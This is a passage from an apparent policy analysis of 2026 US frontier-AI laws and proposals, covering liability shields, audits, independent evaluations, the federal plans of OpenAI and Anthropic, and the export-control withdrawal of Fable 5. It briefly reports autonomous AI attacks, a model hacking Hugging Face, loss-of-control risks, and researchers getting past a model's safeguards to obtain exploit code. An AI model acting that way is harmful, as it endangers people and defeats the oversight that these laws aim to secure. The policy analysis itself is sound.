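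The Carnegie guide is not an independent assessment of the approach. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the guide and the California Report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the report and helped write the guide. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the guide's advisers, now works at OpenAI. Another contributor has moved to the state office that receives the incident reports. The guide discloses all these moves. Its list of gaps is credible partly because its writers had reason to present the law favourably.

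The two reviews agree that flexibility is an advantage. After the hack, OpenAI began to rewrite its safety framework without having to wait for a legislature to change the law. But a company under pressure from competitors could weaken its framework just as quickly, as long as it published the new version and gave its reasons. Customers, journalists and investors might object, but if every leading company weakened its framework at about the same time, customers would have no safer competitor to turn to.

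SB 53's disclosure rules also give officials no power to stop a release. Suppose a developer truthfully reports that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that the model's safeguards fail in one attempt out of ten. If the developer's framework allows release at that level of risk, the developer has complied with the law. Officials would know about the danger in time to warn the public or ask the legislature for new powers.

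## Illinois and Massachusetts, 2026: a liability shield and independent audits

California and New York made large developers publish safety frameworks but did not settle who pays after a catastrophe or require outsiders to check the frameworks. Legislators in Illinois and Massachusetts took up both issues in 2026. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic first disagreed over a *liability shield*, a law that protects companies that meet stated conditions from lawsuits. Both later supported yearly audits there. In Massachusetts, the two companies disagreed over how much outside evaluators should examine.

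### What SB 3444 would have excused

In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. The bill would have exempted a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a report on the model.

A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to result either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield would clearly have covered an AI agent that attacked hospitals without being told to. If a user had ordered the attack, as in the hospital example, the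 developer would have had to argue that the user's intervention was not meaningful.

Negligence requires only a lack of reasonable care, whereas recklessness usually means that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Under SB 3444, a developer that was merely careless would have paid nothing for a critical harm, though it would still have paid for smaller ones. If an agent broke into the hospitals by itself because its developer had carelessly overlooked a fault in the safeguards, the developer would owe $900 million for $900 million in damage but nothing for $1 billion in damage.

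Because recklessness depends on what a company knew, the bill would also have given developers a reason not to look too closely for dangers. The protocol needed only a high-level summary of the developer's tests, and the developer could choose the tests and redact trade secrets. The bill set no minimum standard for safeguards and required no audit. A developer had to follow its protocol only until it released the model. A developer that stopped monitoring for misuse after that would have kept the shield unless a court found that stopping was reckless.

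A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified for the liability shield by agreeing to follow Europe's Code of Practice, or by letting a federal agency test its models and publish information about the results. OpenAI had already signed the Code, so it could probably have qualified without changing its practices.

### OpenAI's testimony and Anthropic's opposition

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs team testified for the bill. She argued that inconsistent state rules "could create friction without meaningfully improving safety", and that state laws work when they move the country towards a common federal system (PPC Land, 2026). *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses in Illinois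 use the technology.

These reasons support uniform rules, but they don't justify excusing carelessness. California and New York had no such shield, so an Illinois shield would have made state laws less uniform. OpenAI also told Politico that it wanted penalties for non-compliance similar to those in California and New York, but SB 3444 set no fines.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). "All" was an exaggeration, since developers would still have been liable for reckless conduct and for smaller harms.

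Anthropic instead supported Illinois's SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have had to report any breach of the plan and any passage too unclear to judge compliance. Such an audit might have exposed the ambiguity in OpenAI's framework before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Unlike California's SB 53, the bill would also have required developers to report a loss of control that revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt.

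SB 3261 was also stricter than the rules Anthropic had asked California for in 2024. A developer's safety plan had to be good enough to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if followed, and the developer could not use or release a model that posed such a risk. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked California to remove this kind of power from SB 1047, although the fines there could have been more than ten times as large. Its support for SB 3261 suggests it had become more willing to let officials judge a safety plan, at least when the fines were small.

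Two legal scholars criticised SB 3444's standard of fault. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that the law does not commonly require intent or recklessness to hold companies liable for highly dangerous activities, and that fault typically does not matter at all. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, called the bill "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost complete protection from lawsuits over extreme events in return for very little.

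Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which opposed the bill, said that 90 per cent of people it polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability. As he described it, the question did not mention the conditions a company would have to meet to qualify. Cunningham said in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief.

### Whether disclosure is worth a shield

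The threat of lawsuits discourages companies from being honest, which is a better argument for a shield than the ones OpenAI gave. If a company writes that its safeguards fail in one attempt out of ten, victims can later use this against it in court. Its lawyers will therefore prefer vague language, and the public will learn less. A legislature might reasonably limit victims' compensation after a disaster in return for frank information that helps prevent one.

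Supporters could add that courts will judge a developer's precautions with hindsight. After a catastrophe, it will be clear which safeguard failed, and a jury may think the developer should obviously have fixed it. A careful company that expects juries to make this mistake might hold back a useful model.

However, SB 3444 would have done little to encourage honesty, because a company that admitted knowing about a serious danger would have given victims the evidence they needed to prove recklessness and defeat the shield. Legislators could encourage honesty more directly by stopping victims from using a published risk report as evidence while still letting them sue. To protect careful companies from being judged in hindsight, a law could presume that a company took reasonable care if an independent evaluator had found its safeguards adequate, and let victims try to prove otherwise.

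The usual objection to a shield, that it removes the incentive to be careful where the possible harm is greatest, is only partly right because of the judgment-proof problem. The company in the earlier example would skip the precaution against a trillion-dollar disaster with or without a shield, but with a shield the government would need a larger fine to change its decision.

The shield would do more damage where the company could pay for the harm it caused. Suppose a $200 million precaution cuts the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 2 to 1 per cent. It prevents $500 million in expected harm, so skipping it is negligent. Without a shield, a company that skips it faces $1 billion in expected liability, so it takes the precaution. With the shield, the company saves $200 million by skipping it, as long as a court would call that careless rather than reckless.

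Nuclear law limits liability too, but it also provides money for victims. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the industry's insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to PPC Land. SB 3444 included no insurance requirement or compensation fund, so victims or taxpayers would have borne the loss. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI suggested requiring insurance instead, because it would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are. A shield would reduce that incentive because developers would have less liability to insure.

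Weil warned against copying only part of the nuclear system. He said that scientists understand fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents, but that there is no comparable agreement about AI. If the government covered the largest AI losses without regulating the developers, it would in effect give up on reducing those risks.

Above all, Illinois did not need to offer a shield to obtain disclosure, since California and New York had obtained it without one.

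### SB 315 and yearly audits

Illinois soon did the same with another bill, SB 315. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). OpenAI switched its support to SB 315. Anintent quotes a statement to NBC News in which Radice called the bill "a thoughtful framework for frontier AI safety." Anthropic says it was the first developer to back SB 315.

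Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must then hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the auditor must describe any failure to comply and make recommendations. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

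In July, OpenAI's Chris Lehane praised Illinois for "requiring independent verification of key disclosures". *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists audits among the essential elements that state laws should share. Lehane did not mention the liability shield or explain why OpenAI had wanted it. He mainly argued that states should adopt similar laws. Niedermeyer had made the same argument for SB 3444, but it fits SB 315 much better.

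This kind of audit can catch a company that breaks its promises, but it does not show whether the promises are good enough. In the earlier hacking example, the company that adds safeguards at eight-hour challenges and the one that waits for 40-hour challenges would both pass if they followed their own rules.

### How far evaluators should go in Massachusetts

Massachusetts legislators considered having outsiders examine the models themselves. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Anthropic endorsed a version of the bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the findings. It also let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. On 21 July, OpenAI endorsed a weaker version, which Axios reports had none of these provisions. The bill the Senate debated two days later did allow the attorney general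 to sue.

The terms of the version Anthropic endorsed match those of *Amendment #166 to H5562*, a proposal in the Massachusetts House of Representatives. The state Senate went further, passing a bill on 24 July with a requirement for an evaluation at least every 120 days. *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment, had proposed that requirement the day before.

| | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts House amendment | Massachusetts Senate text |
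|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of compliance | Yearly, from January 2028 | Yearly, from July 2027 | Yearly, from January 2027 at the earliest |
| Independent evaluation of models | None | At least every 180 days | At least every 120 days |
| Status in early December 2026 | Law | Not in the bill the House passed | In negotiation with the House |

Under the Senate text, a developer would publish its own assessment of catastrophic risk at least every 180 days. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models, including unreleased ones, and could question its staff. The evaluator would then publish its own view of each risk and state whether it disagreed with the developer. In the hacking example, it could report that waiting for 40-hour challenges was too dangerous.

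Anthropic called the Senate's proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026). OpenAI and Google opposed it. By then, OpenAI accepted independent audits in Massachusetts, but only of the Illinois kind. In August, it wrote to the negotiators and the provision's sponsor, Senator Barry Finegold, asking Massachusetts to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). In September, OpenAI also backed a federal requirement for independent audits.

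Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. But the state decides what a car inspection covers, and a developer in Illinois writes much of the checklist for its own audit. To find out whether the checklist leaves out a danger, an evaluator has to examine the model.

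OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of models that defend against cyberattacks. The Senate text doesn't make a developer wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt development. The reviews could still cause some delay by taking up safety staff's time. The lack of a waiting period is also a weakness, because a model released midway between evaluations could be in use for two months before an outsider examined it.

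Lehane argued in July that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have access to classified information. His argument is reasonable for tests related to biological or nuclear weapons, but less persuasive for hacking or loss of control. The Massachusetts proposal would also have private evaluators, not state officials, conduct the reviews.

Two trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), made the more specific criticism that mandatory audits are premature without recognised standards and qualified auditors. They asked the state to study first whether it could establish them. The Senate text partly supports their complaint. It gives the attorney general a year to plan standards for evaluators, but the first evaluations could be due before then. Legislators could fix this by starting the evaluations a few months after the standards appear. The associations proposed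 no start date, so their study could postpone the rule indefinitely.

Another flaw in the schedule is duplicated work. A developer that updated its risk report every 180 days would need at least two evaluations of each report, often by different evaluators. Six large developers on that schedule would need at least 24 evaluations a year, and there may be few qualified evaluators. The House amendment avoids the duplication by putting both reports and evaluations on a 180-day schedule.

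The evaluators' independence is also uncertain, because the developer would choose and pay them. The Senate text forbids payment that depends on the results, but an evaluator might still soften its findings to be hired again. To reduce that pressure, the text calls for the attorney general to arrange government or pooled funding and allows the state to publish ratings of evaluators.

The evaluation requirement is part of a $575 million economic development bill that Governor Maura Healey originally proposed without AI rules. The House passed its version, also without AI rules, by 148 votes to 2 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from the two chambers had not reached agreement by 3 December. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass a common text by 5 January 2027.

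## June to September 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic propose federal rules

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about outside testing in Massachusetts, but both had long said they would prefer a federal law. Each proposed one in June 2026. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) announced its proposal at the start of the month. Anthropic followed about a week later with its Advanced AI Framework and an essay by Dario Amodei. Both companies would make outside testing of the most capable models compulsory, but they disagreed over whether the government should be able to stop a model that does badly in the tests.

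### What had changed since 2024

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can use to break into computers. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to the summary Anthropic published with Amodei's essay. Amodei took this as proof that AI models had become strategically important to countries. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and serious risks from AI systems acting by themselves might come soon after.

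In the essay, Amodei also defended Anthropic's earlier caution. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day help produce biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He argued that a law written then could have imposed pointless duties and missed the main risks, while transparency rules would supply evidence for more precise laws later. He wrote that now "the risks are clearly here". His change of position roughly fits Anthropic's August 2024 forecast that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years.

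This argument is strongest for hacking, which Mythos Preview had shown it could do. Amodei wanted the same rules for biological weapons and loss of control, although he described those dangers as still to come. He could reply that waiting for equally clear evidence about biological weapons would be reckless, since he believes attackers who use them have a strong advantage over defenders.

Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. He added that the most powerful systems might later resemble nuclear materials and need stricter rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. A White House executive order that month relied on voluntary testing.

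### The two proposals compared

In *recursive self-improvement*, one of the risks in the table, AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, before public release; certified private assessors at intervals; an auditor checks compliance yearly | The developer; at least one independent evaluator, regularly; perhaps a government agency later |
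| Which risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment; recursive self-improvement | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated research that makes these three worse |
| Can anyone block a release? | No; CAISI recommends safeguards, and the developer decides | Yes, in the main design Anthropic offers; an agency can act on any of four listed violations |
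| If the tester runs late | The developer may release without penalty | No deadline; a missing or rushed evaluation is itself a violation |
| Liability | Developers stay accountable for severe harms, with no "blanket" safe harbour | Compliance gives no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability |
| State laws | Congress preempts those on the same risks once the federal framework is in place | Congress preempts only if its law is at least as strong as the framework, and only for the functions it covers |
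| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | Fines that rise with global revenue and repeated violations, with no percentages |

OpenAI had changed its position on liability since supporting SB 3444 in Illinois, but the word "blanket" would still allow a conditional liability shield like the one in that bill. The Institute for Security and Technology called OpenAI's wording a stance rather than a standard. Congress would still have to decide how careful a developer must be, who may sue, and whether complying with the federal rules counts in the developer's favour. Anthropic addresses only the last question, by ruling out any presumption that a developer who complied was careful enough.

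The fines Anthropic proposes could be much larger than those in state law. A fine of 1 per cent of revenue would be $500 million for a company with $50 billion in sales, whereas California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

### Testing without a veto

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. OpenAI argued that a new agency should take on duties gradually and that no single institution should act as gatekeeper. It also wanted to keep releasing models in frequent steps.

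Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, thought the way to keep testing from becoming a licensing system was to have a civilian agency do mostly unclassified tests. But OpenAI also wrote that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the safeguards. That principle is hard to reconcile with letting the developer of a dangerous model make the final decision about it.

The value of a veto depends partly on how companies would respond to a bad result without one. In the earlier licensing example, the regulator holds back 3 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones. Suppose that under OpenAI's plan, developers release the safe models at once and fix 2 of the 3 dangerous ones before release. The veto then stops one more dangerous model but delays 9.5 safe ones. At $50 million per delay, that costs $475 million, slightly more than the $400 million of harm expected from a dangerous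 model in that example. The veto would clearly be worthwhile for a model that could start a pandemic.

Developers may also respond less well than this. A company whose rival is about to release a model has reason to dismiss a warning as a false alarm, and about three-quarters of the warnings in the example are false alarms. The institute notes that OpenAI's plan would then rely on publicity before the release and liability after any harm, neither of which can undo a catastrophe.

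The rule on missed deadlines weakens the plan further. Suppose CAISI has 30 days to test each model and has two teams, each of which needs the full 30 days per model. They could test 24 models a year if developers submitted them evenly. But if five companies submit models in the same month, three can go on sale untested. Competition gives companies a reason to release at about the same time, so models would be most likely to go untested when developers were hurrying most. The institute suggests replacing automatic permission with a limited extension, which would still protect developers from indefinite delays.

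thezvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubted that the government would stand by after an alarming result. He expected national security officials to step in with or without specific authority, and the large developers to cooperate. If he is right, a law that gives nobody a veto would leave the government with an informal one that no law limits.

### A power to block, with limits

Anthropic would write the power into law and restrict it. Under its main design, an agency could act only if one of four things had happened:

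- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

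Anthropic also listed safeguards against abuse of this power. The agency would have to ask a court for these remedies and could not rely on its own opinion of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could appeal quickly. These limits address the danger, discussed in the section on licensing, that officials might base approval on a model's political answers.

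In an emergency, the agency might be allowed to act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. In *AI #173*, thezvi asked what would count as an imminent risk. Soon after Amodei's essay, the government froze Anthropic's newest models at very short notice, although thezvi saw no imminent danger. Under Anthropic's design, officials could still make that mistake, but they would soon have to defend it in court.

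thezvi also called the proposal a licensing regime, which overstates it. A licensed developer must wait for permission, but Anthropic's framework requires no approval, and the evaluator reviews the developer's models at intervals rather than before every release. In the hospital example, the company could put its model on sale before an outsider had examined it. If an evaluator later found that the safeguards were too weak, the agency could sue to restrict the model, perhaps before the attack nine months after release. The framework is therefore weaker than Amodei's comparison with the FAA suggests, since the FAA approves designs in advance.

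It may be even weaker in practice, because Anthropic presents the blocking power as one of several possible approaches and says that legislators could start with a lighter one. Amodei is firmer in his essay, where he says that the government should block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards.

The closed list of violations also limits how the agency can respond to new evidence. If intelligence officials learned that terrorists were using a model that its evaluator had judged safe, the agency could not go to court on that ground alone. It would first need a new assessment, or a fault in the old one. Congress could fix this by letting the agency order a new assessment when it has new evidence.

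### Models used only inside a company

thezvi's other main objection was that Anthropic's proposal ignores models that a company develops and uses internally, which he considers one of the main ways for things to go wrong. This is unfair to the reporting rules. Developers would have to include in their six-monthly risk reports any internal model that was substantially riskier than the ones they sell, and evaluators would have access to a developer's most capable models.

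He has a stronger case about the blocking power. Anthropic would let the agency act against risks from models "as deployed" but does not make clear whether that phrase covers use by a company's own staff. Its proposal mentions "internal deployments" elsewhere, so a court might decide that the phrase does cover such use. Even then, the agency could not stop a training run. OpenAI would have certified assessors examine internal use regularly, but only to keep officials informed.

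Both proposals also define incidents so narrowly that OpenAI probably would not have had to report the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's blueprint would require reports only about deployed models. Anthropic's framework, like SB 53, counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

### Preemption before the tests exist

The Institute for Security and Technology mainly criticized OpenAI's blueprint for imposing duties that depend on things nobody has built yet. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and few auditors are qualified to examine frontier models. OpenAI also left "severe risk" undefined, although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all use the idea. The institute noted that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and that four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies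 must report.

Preemption, however, could take effect at once. If Congress passed OpenAI's plan in 2027, the duty to publish safety frameworks could apply from the start, because Congress could copy it from existing state laws. But if CAISI was not ready to test models until 2030, then for three years states could not require their own tests and no federal tests would take place. thezvi feared that Congress might then never return to the subject.

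OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", which could mean either that Congress has passed it or that it works. Anthropic's condition is stricter, but it could still allow preemption before the agency is ready, because it depends only on the strength of the law that Congress enacts. Congress could prevent that by delaying preemption until the first federal evaluations are complete.

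The lack of agreed tests is also a problem for Anthropic's plan. Evaluators would have to start within six months of the law's passage, and a company facing a ban would surely dispute any finding of "significant" risk. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluation does not exist, and proposes standards and public or pooled funding to build one.

The institute also asked who would design the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements with the developers' help, which is hard to avoid because they employ most of the experts. But whoever designs the measurements will largely determine which models count as dangerous. The institute recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders check them, and make the final decisions itself.

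### Hassabis's industry body

In July, Demis Hassabis proposed giving the job to a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. Hassabis expected AI companies to provide most of the new body's funding, because it would need top researchers and a lot of computing power. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. It would consult developers about them at first, but later it would write its own secret tests so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

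He told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board. If the plan reached its compulsory stage, it would be stricter than either June proposal, because no frontier model could be sold in the United States without passing. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The idea attracted unusually broad support. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Altman and Musk called it thoughtful, and Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it. Even David Sacks saw merit in it and preferred it to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body. But supporters and opponents of compulsory approval can both back a voluntary first stage, so the praise is weak evidence of how many would accept the second. Yoshua Bengio asked for a "clear and precise roadmap" from the first stage to the second,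 and for independent audits.

FINRA's own record is mixed. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as restricted, but applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy that advises on lawsuits against such firms, thought at least 13 deserved it.

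Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare the funding arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which took money from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Their proposal would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what "safe" means. Research institutes and civil rights groups would carry out the evaluations. Companies would commit both money and access to their models for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies.

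### Licensed private regulators

The body Hassabis proposed would be the only one of its kind. Amodei suggested that several private organisations might do the testing instead, with the government authorising and inspecting them. He called this approach "regulatory markets". Competition might produce faster and better tests, and a backlog at one organisation would not delay every developer.

Developers could also reward lenient evaluators with their business. Suppose three licensed evaluators detect 80, 60 and 40 per cent of dangerous models. If every developer picks the most lenient, 40 per cent are caught, compared with an average of 60 per cent if the government assigns evaluators at random. Anthropic suggested random assignment among highly rated evaluators, particularly when the stakes are high. This would remove much of the incentive to be lenient, but it would also remove some of the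 competition for customers that is supposed to improve the tests, so ratings would have to provide that incentive instead.

The Institute for Security and Technology questioned whether the country needs private evaluators. The federal government uses them to check the security of cloud computing services because there are too many for officials to assess. But there are only about five frontier developers, so officials could test the models themselves. This might be quicker, and would avoid using evaluators who depend on the developers for payment. The case for private evaluators would be stronger if the number of models rose sharply or the government could not hire enough experts.

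### Rules that reach only a few companies

Critics suspected that the companies were asking for rules that would protect them from competition. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that more regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, but start-ups and open-source developers would struggle.

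In August, Sacks accused Amodei of seeking *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and help smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). The framework's exemption for smaller companies supports this claim.

A smaller company loses its exemption when it catches up. The Institute for Security and Technology described the tests and audits in OpenAI's plan as a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take up 5 per cent of the research budget of a company that had just crossed the $1 billion research spending threshold Anthropic proposed. The same amount is less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $65 billion a year by August. The rules would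 give the leaders some advantage, but a company that can spend $1 billion on research could probably afford to comply.

Sacks also warned that models would wait in long queues for approval at a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Anthropic's framework requires no such approval, but the complaint applies better to the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan, which Sacks had received more warmly. A body that depends on the leading companies for funding would also be easier for them to capture than a government agency.

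Kahn answered the general charge by comparing AI companies to restaurants. Large chains can comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. Frontier AI is much harder to enter than the restaurant business, so new rules could affect competition more. But a rule that happens to benefit Anthropic may also prevent a disaster.

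### OpenAI's statement in September

On 9 September, Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. OpenAI's June blueprint had already proposed compulsory testing. The main change was that OpenAI, according to Lehane, now expected to support bills that materially raised safety standards, even if it would have designed them differently.

He also endorsed four bills that California's legislature had passed. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. SB 1119 would protect children who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards. OpenAI came to support some of these bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities, though Lehane did not say which.

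As a further reason for supporting SB 813, Lehane said that California could set the rules until Congress acted, although OpenAI would still prefer a federal system of independent assessment. In 2024, OpenAI had used its preference for federal law as an argument against SB 1047. The change was a smaller concession than it might seem, because none of the four bills, as Lehane described them, would let California block a frontier model.

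Lehane also went further on incidents than OpenAI had in June. He wanted developers to notify the victims when a model under development gets past another organisation's security and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face hack and probably the hijacking of the German website in May.

The largest unresolved question was who could enforce the agreement he wanted among governments on when AI development should slow or stop. Lehane referred Congress to the June blueprint, under which CAISI could not block even a single release. According to Axios, Altman had separately proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets as leverage. Such a forum might be able to enforce a limit, but it would need agreement among governments, whereas Congress could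 give an American agency that power without other countries' consent.

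## June to December 2026: government approval in practice

Congress did not act on either company's June proposal, but that month the Trump administration began deciding who could use the most capable models. It forced Anthropic to take two models offline and asked OpenAI to hold back another. Both actions came within weeks of an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing.

### The executive order of 2 June

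The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for examining the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified. A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom officials would help choose. The order calls for measuring only hacking ability, so it provides no check on whether models could help people make biological weapons or escape human control.

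The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because it does not stop officials from restricting a model under another law, as they did ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems.

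On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the customers affected included the NSA, which was using Mythos 5.

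Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. It argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow bypass would, if applied generally, stop nearly all new releases. Amodei had called two days earlier for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic repeated that request in the statement, but asked for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

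Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the directive withheld an ability that attackers could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

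On 26 June, the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments. As reported, the commitments are too general for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic has met them.

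Anthropic also trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

### The wait for GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to a small group, 20 according to Quartz (2026). Quartz also reports that Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

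Officials disagreed in public about whether they had approved anything. Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A week later, a White House official denied that OpenAI had received clearance. Citing the June order, the official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but the government had just taken a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to expect an order if it refused.

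Both companies objected to the process but accepted government testing. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. The company wanted a repeatable procedure for future releases. On the day of the public launch, Altman said that government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick", as Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*. Anthropic went further and wanted Congress or another lawmaker to put the rules into "strong regulation" that applied equally to all frontier developers.

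### The August framework and the September Accord

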